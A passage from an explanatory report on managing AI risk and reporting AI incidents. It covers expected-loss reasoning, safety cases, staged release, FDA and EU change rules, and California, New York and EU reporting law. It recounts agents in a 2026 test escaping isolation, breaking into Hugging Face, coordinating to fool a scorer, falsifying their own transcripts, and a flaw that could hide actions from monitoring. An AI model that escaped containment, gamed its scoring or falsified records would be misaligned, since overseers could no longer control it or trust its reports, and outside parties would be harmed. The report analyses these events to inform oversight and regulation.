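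A safety case can still fail if its author overlooks a danger. For example, the shop's argument would no longer hold if the agent found a password for the payment account in an old email. This is Wildavsky's objection again, and the best answer is to include in the safety case an argument about what happens if the main safeguard fails.

### An expected-loss example

A simple formula helps to compare the two approaches:

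expected loss per year = incidents per year × [immediate harm + harm per hour × (hours to detect + hours to fix)]

In this invented example, a shop has six incidents a year. Each does £1,000 of harm immediately and £100 more for every hour it continues, and the shop takes 48 hours in total to detect and fix it. Each incident therefore costs £5,800, and the yearly loss is £34,800. The last column shows the same shop with an agent whose failures each do £100,000 of immediate harm.

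| Change | Yearly loss, £1,000 immediate harm | Yearly loss, £100,000 immediate harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | £34,800 | £628,800 |
| Halve the time, to 24 hours | £20,400 | £614,400 |
| Halve the rate, to three incidents | £17,400 | £314,400 |

Halving the rate saves more in both columns because it halves the whole loss, while halving the time doesn't reduce the immediate harm. But the difference is small in the first column, so the cost of each measure can determine which is the better choice. If better alarms cost £3,000 a year and better prevention costs £16,000, the shop gains £11,400 from the alarms and only £1,400 from prevention. The shop could also match the benefit of halving the rate by cutting the response time to 19 hours.

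In the second column, no response is fast enough. Even if the shop fixed every fault instantly, it would still lose £600,000 a year.

The formula treats the incident rate and the response time as independent, but they often aren't. Suppose the shop adds a week of tests before every release. The tests halve the number of incidents, but they also delay each fix by 168 hours. If each incident causes £1,000 of immediate harm, the tests raise the yearly loss from £34,800 to £67,800. If each causes £100,000, they lower it from £628,800 to £364,800. The shop could avoid much of this delay by rolling back to a version it has already tested.

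The formula also assumes that harm accumulates at a constant rate and that the shop eventually detects every incident. Unnoticed failures are missing from the count, so both the incident rate and the response time look better than they are.

An average also doesn't distinguish losses a business can survive from losses that ruin it. A £10 million leak once a century costs an average of £100,000 a year, but a shop that the leak bankrupts in the third year can't spread the loss over the other 97. The formula also doesn't show who bears the loss. In July 2026, part of the loss fell on a company that had not taken part in the test that caused it.

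### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws, and it had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Agents running these models broke out of their isolated test environments and into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible.

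OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' activity, but they advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI shuts down the service the agents had compromised and revokes their credentials |
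| 7 July | Security tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and build another message board |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, informs Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |

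Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

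The agents also tried to falsify the records that investigators would need. Roughly 7% of the transcripts examined contained entries that did not match the commands the agents had run, though all of these falsifications were small. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. They did not check OpenAI's report, so the account of the earlier warnings comes only from the company.

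The alert of 19 July came eight days after the intrusion began and six days after it ended, so no response to it could have prevented the break-in. Containment still mattered, because agents were by then gaining wider access to OpenAI's own systems. The company stopped the test and removed the accounts the agents had created. It reported shutting down all work with that family of models by 23 July, but found and stopped another saved version on 29 July. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the model most responsible.

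The problem went beyond detection. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI missed or failed to act on three earlier warnings. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signals. Other staff had seen the message board, but the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about it or understand its importance.

OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion. That would have been early enough to prevent it, which suggests that fast detection can prevent harm that develops in stages. But this is the company's own estimate, made after it knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the staff who investigated the June alert found the right test but let it continue.

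### Pauses and faster controls

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused the use of its most advanced models in research systems where they could run code or use tools with internet access. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for deployment. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold longer, partly because of the intrusion and partly because of the unreleased Astra model's growing hacking ability.

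These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the model and paused training of its most capable models until 1 October, when it resumed training without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI has also tried to respond faster. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, and in the most serious cases staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. A central control can then stop the affected models' output within 35 seconds, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report.

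An hour is much shorter than the eight days that passed in July, but the agents exchanged more than 500 messages and files an hour on average, so a lot could still happen before anyone pressed the button. Responding this fast also requires monitoring, which Help Net Security says uses about 20% of the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

The monitoring itself needs protection. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that an earlier review had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this.

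### Safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable models). OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

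Several of OpenAI's guidelines address weaknesses that the July incident exposed. A training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Developers should store agents' transcripts where agents can't alter them, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains. Several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

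The incident also shows how a safety case could mislead. OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environment the agents escaped from, so a safety case that relied on it would have looked sound on 7 July. A stronger one would have explained what the agents could reach if the isolation failed, and how soon somebody would know. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a company could follow all of them and still have no written argument for the safety of the finished product.

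### Limits set by severity

An operator can prevent severe harm and respond to the rest. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) takes this approach to whole models, requiring advance preparation for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The last condition describes the second column of the expected-loss table, where most of the loss remains even if the response is instant.

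OpenAI's framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A Critical model could create new routes to severe harm, so it also needs safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level, in cybersecurity.

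The earlier threshold for safeguards during development makes sense after July, when a model caused damage before it was released. But the thresholds depend on what a developer can measure. In 2025, OpenAI listed long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards as risks it was still studying, so they weren't subject to its full requirements. Both contributed to the intrusion. The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promises to confirm and announce the reason first.

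The shop can set different limits for different actions. It might let the agent answer questions about boots without approval, since the shop can correct a wrong answer, but require a person to approve any refund above £200. It should not give the agent any way to export customers' addresses.

### Staged release

A staged release applies the canary release to groups of users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's progress into research, use by employees and use by the public, with a safety review between stages. During research, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies most on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains access to real systems, OpenAI relies more on the model's training and on controls in the surrounding software.

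Small release stages are good at finding common failures but can easily miss rare ones. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 uses, a trial of 1,000 uses has only a 9.5% chance of revealing it, while 100,000 uses after release would produce about ten failures. A shop can fix the fault when it appears if each failure costs £40, but a trial without failures gives little assurance if each one would expose a customer's medical history.

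The first stage also has to be safe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test meant to help OpenAI decide which safeguards its models needed before release, so holding the model back from the public could not have prevented the attack.

### Approving updates in advance

When a manufacturer wants to retrain a medical device's software, a full review of every update prevents some failures but delays repairs, while accepting any update could let a dangerous one reach patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a compromise called a predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the manufacturer's plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each, provided it follows the agreed method.

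The FDA's guidance on AI devices, finalised in December 2024, divides a manufacturer's plan for changes into three parts: a description of the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

Suppose a company sells software that flags possible collapsed lungs on chest X-rays so that doctors read those images first. The company expects hospitals to buy a new type of scanner, and its plan allows it to retrain the software on images from that scanner. Suppose the plan also requires the retrained software to pass a test on 400 X-rays of collapsed lungs that the company did not use in training. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate must be above 90%. The software must also keep false alarms below a set limit and do no worse than before on images from the old scanners.

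If the retrained software finds 372 of the 400, its score is 93%, with an interval of about 90.5% to 95.5%, and the company can release it if it also meets the other two conditions. If it finds 364, or 91%, the interval starts at about 88%, and the company can't release that version under the plan. The company also can't use the plan to add a feature that detects lung cancer, because the FDA never reviewed that change.

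Such a plan depends on the manufacturer controlling when its software changes. A company that built the same device on a provider's model, accessed through an alias, would struggle to comply because the provider could replace the model before the company had run any of the agreed tests.

The EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, the Act explicitly exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

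The FDA and the EU Act differ mainly in who checks the plan. The FDA reviews it before the manufacturer can use it. Under the EU Act, providers of many high-risk systems, including those for recruitment, assess their own systems, so a provider may be the only one to judge whether its planned changes are safe. Medical devices must often be assessed by an outside body under separate EU rules. The Act requires the provider to describe its planned changes and how the system will stay compliant, but it doesn't prescribe the FDA's three-part plan or set a threshold that an update must meet.

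## Who must report AI incidents, to whom and how soon?

The shoe shop that lost £3,200 to wrong refunds did not have to tell any regulator. If its agent had sent 80 customers' home addresses to strangers, European data protection law would have given the shop 72 hours to notify a data protection authority, as it would after any other leak that put people at risk. Laws specific to AI incidents are newer, and most apply to developers of the most powerful models and, in the EU, to companies that sell AI for sensitive uses such as recruitment.

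A report can warn the next victim, let an authority intervene, help a court decide who was responsible, or help other companies avoid the same fault. Who should receive it, and how soon, depends on which of these it is for. When agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company needed to know whose they were, and it learned this from OpenAI four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion. A court can wait months for the same information, provided nobody destroys the evidence.

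In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood the instructions for an approach to Washington and narrowly missed a mountain ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board.

Companies that run the same AI software have the same problem with rare faults. Suppose a fault in a popular serving program spoils one request in 100,000, and 20 operators each handle 50,000 requests a month. Each operator would average half a failure a month and have a 91% chance of seeing at most one, which it would probably dismiss as a fluke. Together they would see about ten a month, enough for somebody to notice what the failures have in common.

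Governments also want incident reports as evidence for later laws. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a study of how California should apply its new AI law, that legislators may lock in bad rules if they act early and may leave people exposed if they wait. Incident reports are one way to find out which risks are real.

### The rules in the EU, California and New York

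*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to report every "serious incident". The Act defines this as a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

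Article 55 of the same Act applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for the first report: two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

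The main rules in the United States are state laws. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and much of the same wording, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 and the Code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
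|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
| Trigger | A serious incident with an established or reasonably likely link to the system | A serious incident involving the model | A "critical safety incident" | A critical safety incident, or a reasonable belief that one has occurred |
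| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Recipient | Market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority for the 24-hour report | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; police or another suitable authority for the 24-hour report |
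| Publication | The article requires none | The article requires none | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | Left to member states | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status | Formally in force since August 2026, but see below | Duty in force since August 2025, fines since August 2026; the Code is voluntary | In force since January 2026 | Begins on 1 January 2027 |

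In both states, a developer with revenue of $500 million or less must report incidents but does not face these penalties if it fails to.

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, the Illinois law adds independent safety audits to duties like those in California.

Article 73 probably has little practical effect yet. Its start date was 2 August 2026, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU's amendments of July 2026 postponed the rules for those systems until December 2027 at the earliest. The Act also required the European Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission missed that deadline and published a draft for comment in September 2025.

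None of these laws requires an ordinary operator in the United States to report anything. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that buying an AI application does not alone make a business a developer under the New York law. But the operator is often the first to learn of a failure, because its customers complain to it. The EU requires deployers of high-risk systems to inform the provider, and Article 73's main deadline can run from the day the deployer became aware of the incident. In California, the shoe shop could choose to report an incident as a member of the public, through the same online portal that developers use. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

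### California's definition in three cases

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

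A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

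**A subtle decline in answer quality.** The Claude Code faults of March and April 2026 occurred while SB 53 was in force. Customers got worse work for weeks, but nobody died, the weights were not stolen, and the model did not deceive Anthropic, so none of the four categories applies. GPT-4o's sycophancy in 2025 is a harder case, because reporters later linked ChatGPT conversations to mental health crises and deaths. Even if such a fault recurred today in a frontier model and contributed to a death, the developer could argue that it had never lost control of the model, because the model was behaving as it had been trained to. SB 53 does not define "loss of control", so the argument might succeed.

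**An agent intrusion without injury.** The attack on Hugging Face caused no deaths or injuries and less than $1 billion of damage, so only the fourth category could apply. Some of the agents falsified records of their own actions, which looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. The exception for tests probably doesn't cover OpenAI, since the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. The deception must also have materially increased catastrophic risk, and whether it did is a matter of judgement. A cautious company would report the incident, but a company that preferred not to would have a respectable argument.

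OpenAI announced its agents' role in the intrusion a day after discovering it, so a 15-day reporting deadline would have changed nothing. An earlier report, on the activity that staff looked into on 27 June, might have helped. If that activity had counted as a critical safety incident, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June, 11 days before the break-in began. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, while the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. However, the June activity was even less likely than the intrusion to meet the definition.

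Suppose an ambulance service uses software, built on a frontier model, that sorts emergency calls by urgency. It gives low priority to a man with chest pains, and he dies while waiting. One death is far below the catastrophic threshold, and nobody tampered with or stole the model's weights, so California's law covers the case only if assigning the wrong priority counts as a "loss of control", which is doubtful. That term would fit much better if the software had ignored a dispatcher's order to send an ambulance.

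The EU's definition is broader here. Under the AI Act, software that ranks emergency calls is high-risk, and a malfunction that leads to a death is a serious incident whether or not anybody lost control. Once the postponed rules apply, the software's maker will have at most ten days to report such a death.

These three cases suggest that California's definition suits disasters but is a poor fit for the failures that have occurred so far. SB 53's whistleblower section defines the first category more broadly than its reporting rules do, and includes stolen weights that lead only to property damage. An employee may therefore have legal protection for disclosing an incident that the company has no duty to report.

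### Reporting a failure nobody can reproduce

Suppose the company behind the emergency-call software reruns the dead man's call 500 times and gets the right priority every time. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate on that call could still be as high as 0.6%. If the software got 0.5% of all calls wrong, a service that takes 2,000 calls a day would sort ten wrongly each day. So the clean reruns are a poor reason to conclude that the software was not at fault.

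The laws differ in how much proof they require before the reporting period begins. Article 73 requires a report as soon as the provider has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", or, for a death, as soon as it suspects a link. The outer limits of 15 days, or ten for a death, run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so it can't extend them by continuing its experiments. New York's period can start when the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident, and the third category requires that loss of control caused the death. A developer could claim that it had discovered a death but not yet its cause, and SB 53 doesn't make clear whether the period would have started.

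All of these rules allow a report before the investigation ends, but they differ in what must follow. Under Article 73, the provider may send an incomplete report first but must complete it later. The EU's Code calls for updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. In California and New York, a developer that learns more "may" amend its report, so it can report on the last permitted day that the cause is unknown and never send an update. Wiley notes that New York's new office can make rules requiring information after an incident, which could close this gap.

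California's form asks for only four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The New York law lists the same four, according to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry. Neither list includes the snapshot, the system prompt version, the failure rate or the number of attempts to reproduce the failure. With only these four items, an official could count incidents but could not investigate one or tell whether two companies had the same fault.

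Some developers will know little about the incidents they report. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, she said that a report about a model modified by an unaffiliated company may describe the limits of the developer's knowledge (statement quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). This is sensible for open-weight models, because their developers usually have no logs from other people's copies.

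Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before it carries out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. This could discourage quick repairs, since nearly every repair alters the system, but the provider does not need the authorities' permission. It can also disable the faulty feature, since containment is hardly an investigation, and save a copy of the system before trying anything else.

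The rule is harder to apply to a product that changes by itself. If the emergency-call software retrained every five hours, the retraining would replace the failed version before anyone had drafted a report. The company would need to keep old weights routinely, which Article 73 doesn't explicitly require.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI system gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. A hearing followed in October.

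OpenAI took at least ten days to pass on the news, and up to 40 if it made the discovery at the start of August. Under the American deadlines, it would have missed a 72-hour limit, which would have expired by 3 September at the latest. It would have met a 15-day limit only if it made the discovery on or after 26 August.

But neither deadline would clearly have applied. New York's law was not yet in force, and an intrusion without deaths or injuries might not meet California's definition, as with the one at Hugging Face. A report to California would have gone to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which SB 53 allows to pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, state agencies and the US federal government. The law does not require anyone to tell the organisation that the model broke into, which was the one that could check its records and fix the vulnerability.

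More than a month passed before the discovery, and no reporting deadline covers that period. A deadline that starts at discovery gives more time to companies that monitor their systems badly. New York's "reasonable belief" standard helps a little, because a developer can't ignore facts it already has, but it doesn't require the developer to look for more.

### California's November 2026 recommendations

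After the summer's incidents, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a way to shut down dangerous models, an idea from a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). On 18 November, Newsom presented the resulting 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), proposes wider incident reporting together with independent testing at every stage from training to deployment.

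Two of the changes would address weaknesses described above. The deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that developers would also have to disclose loss-of-control events such as the attack on Hugging Face. The second change matters more, because a shorter deadline has no effect on an incident that falls outside the definition of a critical safety incident.

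Forty-eight hours is rarely enough to find a cause. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the Claude Code caching bug after it started looking. A report filed that quickly can warn people and let officials act, but it can't explain much, so the shorter deadline would work best with a compulsory second report.

The proposals would also let officials act on reports by ordering a model shut down if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could challenge it in court. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. After each order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance with what it learned,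 so other companies could benefit.

None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Public databases and confidential reports

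Anyone can already read about AI incidents in public collections. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, gathers news stories and submissions, and its editors group those about the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news articles.

These collections help show what kinds of harm occur, but they depend heavily on press coverage. A chatbot that insults a celebrity is more likely to appear in them than a compiler bug that spoils a few answers in every thousand. They also rarely contain logs or model versions. An increase in entries may mean that AI is causing more harm, or only that more journalists are writing about it.

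In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework to make incident records from different countries easier to compare. It lists 29 items of information about an incident, seven of which are mandatory. The framework doesn't oblige any company to report, but governments could adopt it in their own rules. If two regulators record the type of harm and the system involved in the same way, they can find out whether their incidents come from the same fault.

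Aviation is an example of how to obtain reports that would never reach the press. After the TWA crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System and had NASA run it, because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send NASA around 100,000 reports a year. NASA removes identifying details, warns the people who can correct a hazard, and puts reports in a public database.

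Pilots benefit from reporting because the FAA usually won't penalize them for unintentionally breaking a rule if they report it within ten days, even if it learns of the violation in another way. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Airlines must report accidents separately, and investigators examine them in detail, so confidential reports supplement compulsory ones.

AI developers would find it harder than airline crews to report incidents anonymously. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft, so a report without names can stay anonymous. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a detailed account of a failure would often reveal which one was involved. A confidential system would probably suit operators better because there are far more of them. A lesson about one model snapshot may also lose its value when the provider retires it, although lessons about caching,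 routing or test environments should last longer.

### Objections to compulsory reporting

Companies may choose not to report incidents. California's maximum fine is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year and a smaller share for a larger one. If a company thinks it has a one in ten chance of being found out, the expected fine is at most $100,000, which may well be less than the cost of bad publicity. The EU's ceiling of 3% of revenue is 15 times as high for a company of that size. Higher fines would help only with incidents that somebody eventually discovers, so employees who disclose incidents are at least as important. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain staff who disclose serious dangers, but its main protections cover only employees responsible for the risk of critical incidents. The November recommendations would add contractors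 and former employees.

A lower threshold could produce more reports than any agency could read. A chatbot that answers 100,000 requests a day and gets 2% of them wrong makes 2,000 mistakes a day. This is a good argument against reporting every error, but it doesn't justify a threshold of one injury or $1 billion. A regulator could ask for immediate reports of intrusions, deaths and serious injuries, and a quarterly count of lesser failures by type. Singer and colleagues say that California has to decide early how to sort incident information.

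Lawyers may advise a company to write as little as possible, because a report can become evidence against it. That fear is reasonable. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, claiming that it had endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but it gives the developer no immunity, and the attorney general enforces the law. Aviation rules protect people who report promptly and honestly, but investigators can still use other evidence. Full immunity could let a large company escape responsibility for serious harm just by reporting it, so a reduced penalty for prompt reports seems a better compromise.

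Secrecy is a harder problem, because it protects legitimate interests but also keeps others from learning from incidents. A report may describe a security hole that is still open, or reveal how a company trains its models. California exempts the reports from its public-records law for this reason, and so does New York, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The public will see only anonymous totals, and engineers will learn almost nothing from them if three or four companies report in a year. Anthropic's voluntary postmortem on its compiler bug was more useful to other companies than any such summary could be. Regulators could delay publication until the developer has closed the hole, then release the technical cause without the trade secrets.

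One event can trigger several reporting duties. A developer that operates in both California and New York has to report to two recipients on two deadlines, and may have a third of each in Europe. The two states ask for the same four items under nearly the same definition, so a report written within 72 hours could serve for both. Both laws also let the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule. Within the EU, Article 73 avoids some duplication by requiring only reports of fundamental-rights breaches for medical devices and certain other products that already have their own incident rules.

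States could also share the reports they receive. Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that New York use an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel for confidential AI safety reports. Developers would still have to file in each state that requires it, but an official in one state could see that a fault reported there had already appeared in another.
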